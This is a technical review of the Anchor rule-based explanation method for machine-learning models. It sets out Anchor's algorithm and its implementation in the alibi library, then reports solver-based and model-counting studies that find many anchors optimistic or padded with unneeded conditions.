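# The limits of Anchor and other model-agnostic rule explainers: imprecise rules, padded rules and running time

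## What does an Anchor explanation promise, and how is it computed?

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced Anchor, a method that explains individual predictions of a machine-learning model with if-then rules. Given a model and one input, the method returns a short list of conditions that the input meets, with the claim that other inputs meeting them will almost always get the same prediction. In one published example, a model predicts whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, and the rule is that if the person has never married and has no capital gain or loss, the model predicts 50,000 or less. Such a rule is called an anchor because it holds the prediction in place while the rest of the input changes.

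Anchor explanations are local, meaning that they describe how a model behaves around one input, called the instance. The assumption is that a model too complex to summarise as a whole may still behave simply in a small region. LIME, which the same three researchers published in 2016, is also local, but it fits a linear approximation around the instance and gives each feature a weight. Ribeiro and colleagues object that a reader cannot tell how far those weights apply. In a film review that contains "not bad", LIME may give the word "not" a positive weight, and a reader who assumes that "not" is also positive in "not good" will be wrong. The anchor for the same review is the pair "not" and "bad", so a reader can see that it applies only to texts containing both words. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, places LIME's local linear model and Anchor's local rule at opposite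 ends of one design space, and describes Anchor as a widely used baseline. Researchers have also applied Anchor outside computer science; *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) cites a COVID-19 triage system and vegetation maps.

Anchor is also model-agnostic. It works out which features matter only by feeding inputs to the model and reading the predictions, with one model query per input. A model-specific method instead reads the internal structure of one kind of model, such as a decision tree. A decision tree sends each input through a sequence of tests, from the root down to a leaf that holds the prediction. The tests that an instance goes through make up its decision path, which software with access to the tree can read directly. Boosted trees are an ensemble of many small trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it, and the model adds up their outputs.

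### Precision and coverage

Our running example is a bank's loan model with three yes/no inputs: high income, no past default, and owning a car. The model approves a loan only if income is high and there is no past default; owning a car has no effect. As a decision tree, it tests income at the root and past default on the high-income branch, so an approved applicant's decision path contains those two features. The eight possible inputs are equally likely, and the instance to be explained is an applicant who has all three features and gets the loan.

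A rule A is a set of conditions joined by "and", each about a single feature, and every condition must be true of the instance x. To judge a rule, Anchor needs a supply of altered versions of x. These come from a perturbation distribution D. Writing f for the model and z for an altered input drawn from D, Ribeiro and colleagues define two quantities:

precision(A) = probability that f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A

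coverage(A) = probability that z satisfies A

Precision measures how reliable the rule is where it applies, and coverage how often it applies. In the loan example both can be counted by hand:

| Rule | Inputs covered | Of these, approved | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rule (no conditions) | 8 | 2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| High income | 4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| No past default | 4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
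| Owns a car | 4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| High income and no past default | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| High income and owns a car | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| No past default and owns a car | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/8 |

Anchor's aim is a constrained maximisation. Among all rules that hold for x and satisfy

P( precision(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

it looks for the rule with the greatest coverage. The formula contains two different probabilities. The threshold τ, 0.95 by default, is the share of covered inputs that must keep the prediction, so even a rule that meets the standard may fail for one covered input in twenty. The parameter δ is the accepted risk that the sampling has misled the method about whether a rule reaches τ. Both refer to inputs drawn from D, and the guarantee holds only for them.

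In the loan example, two rules reach the threshold. The solution is "high income and no past default", because it covers twice as many inputs as the rule with all three conditions. In general, if a condition can be removed without the precision falling below τ, the shorter rule covers at least as many inputs and usually more. An exact solution would therefore contain no such condition unless removing it left coverage unchanged.

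Anchor estimates a rule's precision from samples because nobody can compute it directly for an arbitrary model. It also searches only a small fraction of the possible rules, because their number doubles with each available condition and exceeds a billion with thirty conditions.

### Conditions and altered inputs

Before the search starts, Anchor needs a list of possible conditions and a way to draw altered inputs. Much of the practical detail is visible in alibi, an open-source library from Seldon. Its version of Anchor builds on code by the 2018 paper's first author, according to the library's documentation page, *Anchors*.

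For tables, a categorical feature gives one condition, such as "married", but a numeric feature first has to be divided into intervals. The table explainer in Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_tabular* splits each numeric feature at its quartiles by default, and each condition places the value on one side of a quartile. Suppose the quartiles of age in the training data are 28, 37 and 48, and the instance is a person of 33. The available conditions are then "age over 28", "age at most 37" and "age at most 48", and a rule can combine the first two into an interval. If the model's prediction changes at age 40, no available condition has its boundary there. With the default intervals, some predictions have no rule that reaches the threshold, though a user can ask for finer ones.

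Ribeiro and colleagues draw an altered input that satisfies a candidate rule by keeping the rule's features fixed and taking all the other features from a single row of a validation dataset. Seldon's code picks training rows at random and overwrites the rule's features with values from rows that satisfy the rule. An altered row may therefore combine one real person's age and marital status with another's occupation, hours and education. If too few training rows satisfy the whole rule, the code assembles values from rows that satisfy parts of it.

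For text, the conditions are words of the instance, and the sampler has to replace words outside the rule. In the 2018 paper, it substitutes random words of the same part of speech, favouring those with similar meanings, to keep the altered sentences coherent. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) points out that the official implementation has a different default, which replaces each word outside the rule, with probability 1/2, with a placeholder for an unknown word. The resulting sentences may be meaningless. Alibi offers both options and a third, in which a language model fills the gaps.

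For images, software first divides the picture into superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. Each condition in a rule is the presence of one superpixel. The 2018 version keeps the superpixels in the rule and pastes a different picture over everything else; alibi can also fill the rest with average colours. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that the distribution is "quite unrealistic here", but argue that the explanation of a "beagle" prediction was still informative because it showed that the network would predict a beagle with high confidence even when the picture around the dog's features showed an underwater scene or a human body.

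### The search

The search begins with the empty rule, which covers every input. Seldon's code tests this rule immediately and returns it if the prediction hardly ever changes under perturbation, which according to Alibi is associated with very imbalanced datasets. Otherwise, each round of the search forms every candidate rule that adds one condition to the current rule, then keeps the most precise candidate.

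Choosing that candidate requires sampling, and each sample requires a model query. A handful of samples will rule out very poor candidates, but candidates that are nearly tied need many. Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each candidate rule is a machine. One pull means drawing an altered input that satisfies the rule and running the model on it. The reward is 1 if the prediction is the same as for the instance and 0 if it differs. The goal is to find the best machine in few pulls, regardless of the rewards collected along the way.

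Anchor chooses among candidates with KL-LUCB, a procedure Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan published in 2013. It keeps lower and upper confidence limits on each candidate's precision, computed from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. At each step it draws more samples for only two candidates, the one with the highest observed precision (the leader) and whichever of the others has the highest upper limit. It stops once that upper limit is no more than a tolerance ε above the leader's lower limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, the leader's true precision is then within ε of the best candidate's. In the 2018 paper, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. Seldon's table explainer has looser defaults of 0.15 and 0.1, and draws samples in batches of 100.

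Ribeiro and colleagues point out that in a greedy search, which keeps a single rule per round, "any suboptimal choice is irreversible". They also note that it returns the first anchor it finds without comparing coverage. They therefore use beam search, which keeps the B best candidates in each round and extends all of them. The 2018 paper uses this version for all its explanations, with B set to 10. The default in alibi is a beam of one, which is the same as the greedy search, so users who want the published algorithm have to set a wider beam.

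After each selection, the method checks whether any surviving rule qualifies as an anchor. In the paper, a rule qualifies once the lower confidence limit on its precision is above τ and fails once the upper limit is below τ. Sampling continues until one of these happens. Seldon's code is more lenient and accepts a rule if its observed precision is at least τ and the lower limit is above τ − 0.05. With the library's default settings, a rule for which the prediction stayed the same in 96 of 100 samples has a lower limit of about 0.903, so the code accepts it at a threshold of 0.95. Under the paper's criterion, the same rule would need more samples.

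The qualifying rule with the greatest coverage becomes the best anchor so far. Adding a condition can never increase coverage, so the search discards any candidate that covers no more than the best anchor, along with any longer rules built from it. The search ends when no candidates remain. With a beam of one, it ends at the first anchor, because all further candidates would be extensions of that rule.

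In principle there is always something to return, because a rule that matches the instance exactly has perfect precision. Once numeric features are intervals this no longer holds, since two inputs can fall into all the same intervals and still get different predictions. When nothing qualifies, Seldon's code issues a warning and returns the candidate with the highest observed precision. (Alibi's documentation describes the fallback as the non-qualifying rule with the highest coverage, which does not match the code.)

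Neither the 2018 pseudo-code nor Seldon's library ever removes a condition from a rule. Both generate candidates only by adding a condition to a rule that survived the previous round, and no later step tries the finished rule with one condition fewer. A wider beam helps indirectly, because a shorter or better-chosen rule may survive alongside a poor one and overtake it, but only if the better rule is already in the beam.

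*Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) described a precursor to Anchor, aLIME, which looked for the shortest rule above the precision threshold rather than the one with the highest coverage. It built the rule greedily and used a different statistical tool, Hoeffding bounds, to decide when one condition was better than the others. Lopardo and colleagues report that Anchor's default text implementation still minimises the number of words instead of maximising coverage, because coverage can take a lot of computation and shorter rules tend to cover more.

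The same researchers prove a result in Anchor's favour for linear text classifiers, in which each word pushes the prediction up or down by a known amount. They show that an idealised Anchor, which examines every possible rule and uses a close approximation to the true precision, selects only words that push towards the prediction and takes the most influential ones first. Runs of the actual software on logistic models for three sets of reviews broadly agreed with this result. They agreed less closely for documents that the model classified with high confidence, where several rules may qualify and the software picks one at random. The result covers only a simple class of models, and the proof leaves out Anchor's sampling and step-by-step search.

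### The search on the loan example

We return to the loan model, with a threshold of 0.95 and a beam of one. The empty rule has precision 1/4, which is below the threshold. The first round has three candidates. "High income" and "no past default" both have precision 1/2, and "owns a car" has 1/4, no better than the empty rule. The gap between 1/2 and 1/4 is larger than either default tolerance, so KL-LUCB will very probably choose one of the two relevant conditions. We'll assume it picks income.

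The second round has two candidates. Adding the car leaves precision at 1/2. Adding "no past default" raises it to 1, because every applicant with high income and no past default gets the loan. This rule qualifies, with coverage 1/4. The only extension adds the car and halves the coverage, so the search discards it and stops. With a beam of two, the search keeps both relevant conditions after the first round and finds the same rule in the second.

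The result depends on which condition the greedy search picks first. If unlucky samples had led it to pick the car condition, it would then have added both relevant conditions and returned all three. That rule also has precision 1, but it covers half as many applicants and includes a feature that the model's tree doesn't use.

### What the 2018 paper reported

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method with simulated users and then with people. The simulation used three tabular datasets (census incomes, re-arrest after prison and loans from Lending Club), with three models for each: a logistic regression, an ensemble of 400 boosted trees and a small neural network. A simulated user received the explanation of one prediction and applied it to a separate test set. Average precision with anchors ranged from 93.4% to 99.7% and was below 95% for two of the nine combinations of dataset and model.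 When the user applied LIME's weights to every test case, average precision was between 65.7% and 81.0%.

A single anchor covered only 1.1% to 28.6% of the test set. To compare coverage at equal precision, the researchers gave the LIME user a confidence cut-off tuned on the test set itself. LIME then covered more cases in five of the nine combinations, and anchors covered more in the other four. The precision figures are averages over many rules, so individual rules can be much less precise even when the average is near 95%.

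The user study had 26 participants, all students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. They saw one or two explanations, and then for each new case either predicted the model's output or answered "I don't know". On the income data, participants who had seen one anchor were right in 100% of the cases they chose to answer, compared with 68.3% for those who had seen one LIME explanation. The anchor group also answered far fewer cases (43.1% compared with 89.2%) and took less time per prediction (13.0 seconds compared with 28.5). But on the re-arrest data, one LIME explanation did as well as one anchor (98.1% for LIME and 97.8% for anchors), and after two explanations of the income model, LIME was slightly ahead (89.9% compared with 87.4%). Of the 26 participants, 21 preferred anchors.

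The study is good evidence that people apply rules more cautiously than weights, and usually more accurately. It provides little evidence about whether a given rule contains the features that the model used, since neither experiment compared the rules with the models' inner workings.

The researchers also listed three limits. Near a decision boundary, where small changes to the instance flip the prediction, an anchor may need so many conditions that it applies to very few other instances. Their example from the income data has nine conditions for an instance with twelve features. Two anchors with opposite predictions may also apply to the same input, though the researchers thought this unlikely. Finally, they considered designing realistic perturbation distributions an open problem for every method that explains a model by perturbing its inputs.

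### Abductive explanations

A stricter kind of explanation allows no exceptions at all. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) gives the definition in two clauses. A set S of features is an abductive explanation of the prediction f(x) if

(a) f(z) = f(x) for every input z in the whole input space that has the same values as x on the features in S, and

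(b) no proper subset of S satisfies (a).

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) calls any set that satisfies clause (a) a weak abductive explanation, even if it fails clause (b). The full set of features is always one, and clause (b) is meant to exclude such uninformative answers. In the loan example, all three features together form a weak abductive explanation, but the only abductive explanation consists of income and past default.

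Other instances have several abductive explanations. Suppose a second bank approves anyone with a high income, and also anyone who has both a guarantor and a clean record. An applicant with all three has two abductive explanations: "high income", and "guarantor and clean record". Clause (b) excludes unneeded features from each explanation but does not select the smallest one. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) uses this distinction to define minimum-size explanations separately.

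Clause (a) is close to requiring a precision of 1. If every feature takes a finite number of values and D gives every input a positive probability, a rule that fixes the features in S at their values in x has precision 1 exactly when S satisfies (a). Anchor's threshold of 0.95 is a weaker requirement. An anchor also allows a whole interval for a numeric feature, while an abductive explanation fixes the feature at its exact value.

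The usual computation also runs in the opposite direction to Anchor's. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) describes how it starts from the complete instance and removes features one at a time. After each removal, a solver searches for a counterexample, an input that agrees with the instance on the remaining features but gets a different prediction. The feature is put back only if a counterexample exists. For the loan applicant, removing the car produces no counterexample, so it stays out. Removing "no past default" produces one, an applicant with high income and a past default. Removing "high income" also produces one, so both conditions stay. The solver can rule out counterexamples only because it has a logical description of the entire model, which a method limited to queries does not have.

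## How often do anchors fail when a solver checks them against the whole model?

Sampling can show that a rule usually holds, but it can't show that the rule has no exceptions, because the samples may not include them. For some kinds of model, a solver can check the rule over the whole input space, using the same counterexample search that produces abductive explanations. If the solver finds an input that satisfies the rule but gets a different prediction, the rule is optimistic. If it proves that no such input exists, the rule always holds.

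Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva checked Anchor and LIME in this way in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019), and to their knowledge they were the first to do so. They used boosted tree models built with XGBoost, a widely used library.

### A pit viper and a toad

The researchers illustrate the check with a small model that sorts zoo animals into seven classes. It has one tree per class, and each tree tests a single feature. The leaf an animal reaches in each tree sets the score for that tree's class, and the model predicts the class with the highest score.

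| Class | Feature tested | Score if present | Score if absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian | Tail | −0.0547 | 0.0079 |
| Bird | Feathers | 0.2853 | −0.0547 |
| Bug | Six legs | 0.1842 | −0.0552 |
| Fish | Fins | 0.1946 | −0.0549 |
| Invertebrate | Backbone | −0.0550 | 0.1088 |
| Mammal | Milk | 0.3615 | −0.0537 |
| Reptile | Venomous | 0.0290 | −0.0445 |

The instance is a pit viper. It is venomous, so the reptile class scores 0.0290, and every other class scores below zero. Anchor explains this prediction with the rule that an animal with no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins is a reptile. A toad from the same dataset meets all four conditions. But the toad isn't venomous, which lowers the reptile score to −0.0445, and it has no tail, which raises the amphibian score to 0.0079. The model classifies it as an amphibian, so the rule is optimistic.

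To find such cases automatically, Ignatiev and colleagues give the solver one true/false variable per yes/no feature and one number per tree. A numeric feature needs one variable for each threshold in the trees, and a categorical feature needs one for each value, with a constraint that exactly one of them is true. Each path through a tree becomes an implication, such as "if the animal has a tail, the first tree contributes −0.0547", and an equation for each class adds up its trees' contributions. Finally, the researchers add the rule's conditions and require some other class to score at least as high as reptile. Any values that satisfy all these constraints describe a counterexample.

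The same method can repair an optimistic rule by replacing it with an abductive explanation. It removes unneeded features starting with those outside Anchor's rule, which tends to keep more of the original rule. The repaired rule for the pit viper is no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. It keeps two of Anchor's conditions, drops hair and teeth (which no tree tests) and adds four others. Venom isn't needed because, when these six conditions hold, the model predicts reptile even if the reptile score is −0.0445.

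### Results on five datasets

For the main experiment, Ignatiev and colleagues trained larger models, with 50 trees of depth 3 per class, on 80% of each dataset. Three of the datasets (adult, lending and recidivism) came from the 2018 Anchor paper. The other two were compas, about criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, and german, about credit risks. They explained all 15,467 unique instances and checked each explanation with the solver. When a rule had no counterexample, they also tested whether it would still have none if a condition were removed.

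| Dataset | Instances | Anchor: optimistic | Anchor: correct, with removable conditions | Anchor: correct and minimal | LIME: optimistic | LIME: correct, with removable conditions | LIME: correct and minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 5,579 | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% | 61.3% | 7.9% | 30.8% |
| lending | 4,414 | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% | 24.0% | 0.4% | 75.6% |
| recidivism | 3,696 | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 94.1% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
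| compas | 778 | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% | 71.9% | 20.6% | 7.5% |
| german | 1,000 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 85.3% | 14.6% | 0.1% |

On four of the five datasets, at least 80% of anchors had at least one counterexample. LIME did better than Anchor on those four, helped by the way the researchers set its explanation length. LIME users must choose how many features an explanation contains, and the researchers used the length of a provably correct explanation. Anchor determines the length itself, and its rules were usually shorter.

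The low figures for removable conditions cover only rules that had already passed the first check, because the researchers didn't test the others for them. A rule that is both optimistic and padded therefore counts only as optimistic. The pit viper rule would be one of these, since hair and teeth have no effect on that model. Few anchors passed the first check, but about two thirds of the correct rules for recidivism and german had removable conditions, although for german that means two rules out of three.

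Rule lengths partly explain the differences between datasets. The table below compares Anchor's rules with the versions the solver repaired or shortened, and gives average times per instance in seconds.

| Dataset | Features | Conditions in Anchor's rule | Conditions in the correct rule | LIME time | Anchor time | Solver check | Solver repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 12 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
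| lending | 9 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| recidivism | 15 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| compas | 11 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| german | 21 | 2.2 | 9.0 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 1.33 | 8.26 |

On lending, a correct rule needs only 1.4 conditions on average, and Anchor's rules are almost as long. Anchor's rules on german have about two conditions, while a correct rule needs nine. Across all five datasets, the share of optimistic anchors rises with this gap in length. The correlation is partly automatic, because every repair adds at least one feature that Anchor left out, but it suggests that Anchor passes the strict test mainly where the model has short exact explanations.

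Neither Anchor nor the solver is consistently faster. The check took less time than Anchor on every dataset except german. Repair was faster than Anchor on compas and equally fast on recidivism, but took about twice as long on adult and lending and 21 times as long on german. The solver can also look for the correct rule with the fewest conditions, which cut the average number of conditions on german from 9.0 to 6.3 but raised the repair time to 63.02 seconds. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, explains why this search takes longer. Removing features one at a time takes a number of checks proportional to the number of features, while finding a smallest explanation is a harder optimisation problem. Ignatiev and colleagues expected their approach to work only for small and medium-sized models.

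### Neural networks

Two 2025 papers repeated the strict test on neural networks, and Anchor did no better. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* compared its own provably correct explanations with those from Anchor and another sampling method, sufficient input subsets. Both sampling methods were faster, but at most 25% of their explanations were sufficient, meaning that the listed features guaranteed the prediction. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* tested Anchor on networks that make predictions about business processes, such as handling helpdesk tickets. Because Anchor was slow, the researchers used only the first 200 cases of each test set and stopped each run after 600 seconds. On every dataset, they could verify fewer than 20% of Anchor's explanations as sufficient.

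Both papers present competing methods. The second also compares explanations of different models, since its own come from networks trained to produce them, while Anchor explained networks with standard training. For tests on neural networks, *FAME* (2026), which develops another method for computing provable explanations, distinguishes exact solvers from verifiers that use approximate bounds. An approximate verifier never certifies a wrong explanation but may fail to certify a correct one, so the share of explanations it confirms is a lower limit on the share that are correct.

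### Did Anchor promise a guarantee?

These results all count a rule as a failure if it has even one exception anywhere. Anchor is designed to find rules with a precision of at least τ under the perturbation distribution D, and it does not guarantee that they have no exceptions. Ribeiro and colleagues had judged their 2016 precursor by a similar standard. They expected a precision close to 95% and measured it on a separate test dataset.

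Anchor's standard is much looser than the solver's. Suppose a dataset has twelve features with four possible values each. A rule with three conditions then covers 4⁹, or 262,144, inputs. If all of them are equally likely, a rule with a precision of exactly 95% meets Anchor's standard despite having about 13,100 exceptions. The rule counts as optimistic if the solver finds even one of them, and that exception may not resemble the instance or anything else in the data.

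Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, defends the strict test by citing the 2018 paper's description of an anchor as a rule such that changes to the other feature values "do not matter". He argues that if they really don't matter, the rule should pass as an abductive explanation. This is a fair point about how readers will interpret a rule stated without its exceptions, but it is weaker as a criticism of the method, because the quoted sentence limits the claim to changes made "locally" and the formal definition that follows allows a share of exceptions.

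A better argument for caring about exceptions comes from *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), which asks whether an explanation narrows down which models could have produced it. Anchors with a precision of 1 always do. Whether less precise anchors do depends on what is already known about the model. They are still informative if the model is a decision tree of limited size, but may not be if the tree can be any size, intuitively because such a tree can confine its exceptions to tiny regions around any points one might ask about. A precision of 95% is therefore more informative about a simple model than about a complicated one, which is a drawback for a method meant for complicated models.

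Insisting on a guarantee has a price, though. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) compared several explainers on random forests, which combine many trees by voting. For the adult dataset, Anchor's rules had 3.07 conditions on average and covered 36% of cases, while rules from a solver-based tool that guarantees sufficiency had 18.80 conditions and covered 3%. Anchor's average precision was between 0.98 and 1.00 on the adult dataset and five others. The researchers had no obvious reason to flatter Anchor, since their own method scored only 0.71 to 0.88 on the same six. (The figures shouldn't be read too finely: some of the guaranteed rules also scored 0.99, where a perfect measurement would give 1.)

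*On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) goes further and argues that some classification tasks have no sufficient explainer, so a low measured score can come from the task, no matter how one perturbs the input. With tabular data, a guaranteed rule always exists, but it may be the uninformative one that lists every feature.

Exceptions can also cause trouble for users who accept a few of them. For example, two anchors can apply to the same input but give opposite predictions, a conflict that Ribeiro and colleagues thought unlikely. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) reran the 2018 experiments on the three original datasets, with boosted trees, random forests, logistic regressions and neural networks, and computed anchors for the whole validation set. Conflicts occurred for every combination of dataset and model, least often with random forests and most often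 with logistic regressions. The model gives only one prediction for an input that both anchors cover, so at least one of any two conflicting anchors must be optimistic.

### Counting the exceptions

A rule fails the strict test if it has even one exception, so the next step is to count the exceptions. The zoo model is small enough that we can do this by hand. Anchor's rule for the pit viper fixes two of the seven features that the model uses, milk and fins, and leaves tail, feathers, six legs, backbone and venom free. These five features have 32 combinations. The model predicts reptile only if the animal has a backbone, no feathers and not six legs, and also has a tail or venom, which leaves 3 combinations. If all combinations are equally likely, the precision of the rule is 3/32, or about 9%. Among the 16 combinations that differ from the pit viper in at most two of the five features, the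 precision is 3/16, or about 19%.

Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, checked anchors against realistic machine-learning models. Model counting means counting the solutions, or "models", of a logical formula. The researchers wrote one formula for all inputs that satisfy an anchor and another for those that also get the same prediction as the instance. The anchor's precision is the second count divided by the first.

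The researchers could not compute exact counts, so they estimated them with a program called ApproxMC3. At the settings they chose, each estimate is guaranteed to have at least an 80% probability of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true count. That guarantee alone is too loose to measure precision well, but earlier tests of the program had found a typical error of about 4%, and the researchers saw similar accuracy in their preliminary runs.

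The models were binarized neural networks, in which weights and activations can only be −1 or 1. This restriction makes it practical to translate a whole network into logic. The networks were small, with about 25 neurons per layer, yet the formula for the recidivism network had 75,000 variables and 290,000 clauses. The researchers ran the original Anchor software with a threshold of 0.95 on 300 random test inputs from each of the adult, lending and recidivism datasets. Anchor reported an average precision of about 0.99 for its rules.

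The counted precision was lower on all three datasets. Over the whole input space, the average discrepancy was 0.13 for lending, 0.25 for recidivism and 0.34 for adult, so the counted precision was roughly 0.86, 0.74 and 0.65. Narodytska and colleagues then repeated the count using only inputs near the instance, meaning those that differed from it in at most half of the features outside the rule. The discrepancies fell to 0.08 for lending, 0.21 for recidivism and 0.20 for adult.

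These results show that anchors can fail the strict test because of many exceptions, not just a few rare ones. On the adult dataset, about a third of the inputs that a typical anchor covered got a different prediction. Even in the restricted set, about a fifth did.

These results don't show that Anchor miscalculated, because the count gives every combination of feature values the same weight, while Anchor draws its altered inputs from real rows of data, where some combinations are common and others never occur. The same rule can have a precision of 0.99 under one distribution and 0.65 under the other. Restricting the count to nearby inputs closes less of this gap than one might expect, because most of those inputs are at the outer edge of the neighbourhood. In the earlier calculation with twelve features, a three-condition rule leaves nine features free, and 12,826 inputs differ from the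 instance in at most four of them. About 80% of those differ in exactly four.

### Leaving out impossible inputs

Some combinations of features can't occur. The hand count for the zoo model included animals with feathers, six legs and no backbone, and a solver checking an income model will include people recorded as both "husband" and "never married". If most counterexamples are impossible cases like these, they give a user little reason to distrust the rule.

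In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) tested how much this objection matters. The objection was to earlier work by the same research group, which includes Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva. They extracted rules that describe the data, such as "if relationship is husband, then status is married", and kept only those with no exceptions in the known data. They then added these rules to the solver's constraints, so that an input had to obey all of them to count as a counterexample.

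The experiment covered 24 public datasets. The researchers divided numeric features into four, five or six intervals, which gave 62 versions of the datasets. For each version they trained a decision list (a chain of if-then-else rules), a boosted tree model with 25 trees of depth 3 per class, and a binarized neural network. Besides Anchor and LIME they tested SHAP, which gives each feature a weight derived from Shapley values, a concept from game theory. The table gives the average share of explanations without a counterexample.

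| Model | Anchor, all inputs | Anchor, impossible inputs excluded | LIME, all inputs | LIME, impossible inputs excluded | SHAP, all inputs | SHAP, impossible inputs excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision list | 24.0% | 73.9% | 6.1% | 31.1% | 49.5% | 91.7% |
| Boosted trees | 13.9% | 73.0% | 38.3% | 60.6% | 72.9% | 93.8% |
| Binarized neural network | 6.6% | 70.1% | 8.2% | 47.9% | 58.9% | 95.0% |

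When the test excludes inputs that the extracted rules forbid, the share of correct Anchor rules on boosted trees rises from about one in seven to almost three in four. Most of the failures in the strict test therefore depended on those inputs, and the objection is largely right about the headline figures of 2019. Marques-Silva concedes that these results are less negative but still considers explanations of this kind unlikely to help build trust in AI.

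SHAP's lead over Anchor is harder to interpret. The solver couldn't check LIME's and SHAP's weights directly, so the researchers turned each explanation into a list of every feature whose weight supported the prediction. That list can be long, and the more features an explanation fixes, the fewer inputs can contradict it.

The corrected figures for Anchor could be wrong in either direction. The extracted rules surely miss some impossible combinations, which makes the test too harsh, but they may also forbid some possible ones, which would make it too lenient. On average, each rule held for more than 99% of unseen data, but each dataset had almost 2,000 rules, and the check excluded any input that broke even one. If the violations were spread evenly, a typical unseen input would break more than ten rules. They probably cluster in a small number of unusual inputs, but those are also the inputs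 on which an anchor would be expected to fail.

Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues also used the solver to shorten the correct anchors. The vast majority had unneeded conditions, and many were far longer than necessary. The solver could remove even more conditions when it used the extracted rules, which makes sense because "married" adds nothing to a rule that already contains "husband". In the 2019 experiment, by contrast, most of the correct anchors came from lending, where rules had 1.3 conditions on average, so there was little to remove.

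Even with impossible inputs excluded, between 26% and 30% of anchors had a counterexample. This count would include a rule with a precision of 96%, which isn't a failure by Anchor's own standard. Judging Anchor by that standard would require counting exceptions among realistic inputs only. *Hard to Explain* (2024), a theoretical paper on how difficult such problems are to compute, defines a count of this kind. It adds a second function that marks each input as realistic or not, and counts only the realistic inputs that match the instance on the chosen features but get a different prediction. Narodytska and colleagues' formula also allows such a restriction, but their experiments used only the distance limit.

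## Do anchors name features that the model did not use for the instance?

A rule can pass the solver's check and still mislead readers about which features the model used. In the loan example, the rule with all three conditions has no exceptions, but an applicant who reads it will think that owning a car helped. To test for this error, researchers need to know which features the model used for each instance. With a decision tree, they can read these features from the decision path, and any other feature in an explanation is an off-path feature.

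A decision tree can be explained without Anchor, but it is a useful test case because the answer is known. A rule's precision can also be calculated exactly for a tree, whereas Narodytska and colleagues could only estimate it for their neural networks. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) uses both properties to compare Anchor with the paper's own method, which works directly from the tree's structure.

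### Counting inputs path by path

Every input follows exactly one path from the root to a leaf, so we can count the inputs on each path separately and add up the counts. Suppose a rule fixes the features in a set S at their values in the instance x and leaves the others free. For a path R and a feature i, let n(i, R) be the number of values of feature i that both the rule and the path allow.

- If the rule fixes feature i, then n(i, R) is 0 when R tests the feature and excludes the instance's value, and 1 otherwise.
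- If feature i is free, then n(i, R) is the number of values that R allows, which means all of them when R doesn't test the feature.

With m features, the number of inputs on the path that satisfy the rule is a product, and the precision is a ratio of two sums:

count(R) = n(1, R) × n(2, R) × … × n(m, R)

precision(S) = (sum of count(R) over the paths that predict f(x)) ÷ (sum of count(R) over all paths)

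The calculation gives every input the same weight. Its running time grows with the size of the tree, not with the number of inputs, which can be extremely large.

Izza and colleagues illustrate the formula with a tree that has three features. The first two can take the values 1 to 4 and the third can be 1 or 2, so there are 32 possible inputs. The instance has the values 4, 4 and 2. It follows the third path in the table, and the tree predicts class 1.

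| Path | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Prediction | Inputs with nothing fixed | Inputs with feature 3 fixed at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 to 4 | not tested | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Second | 2 to 4 | 1 | not tested | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Third | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Fourth | 1 | 1 | not tested | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Fifth | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

When the rule fixes only feature 3, it covers 16 inputs, and 15 of them get the same prediction as the instance, so its precision is 15/16, or 93.75%. With nothing fixed, the precision is 21/32, or about 66%.

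The researchers use these counts to look for a probabilistic abductive explanation, which is a set of features that reaches a stated precision, such as 95%, and has no smaller subset that also reaches it. Their procedure removes features one at a time, as in the usual computation of abductive explanations. It starts with the features on the decision path, which together guarantee the prediction, and puts a feature back only if a recount shows that the precision has fallen below the threshold.

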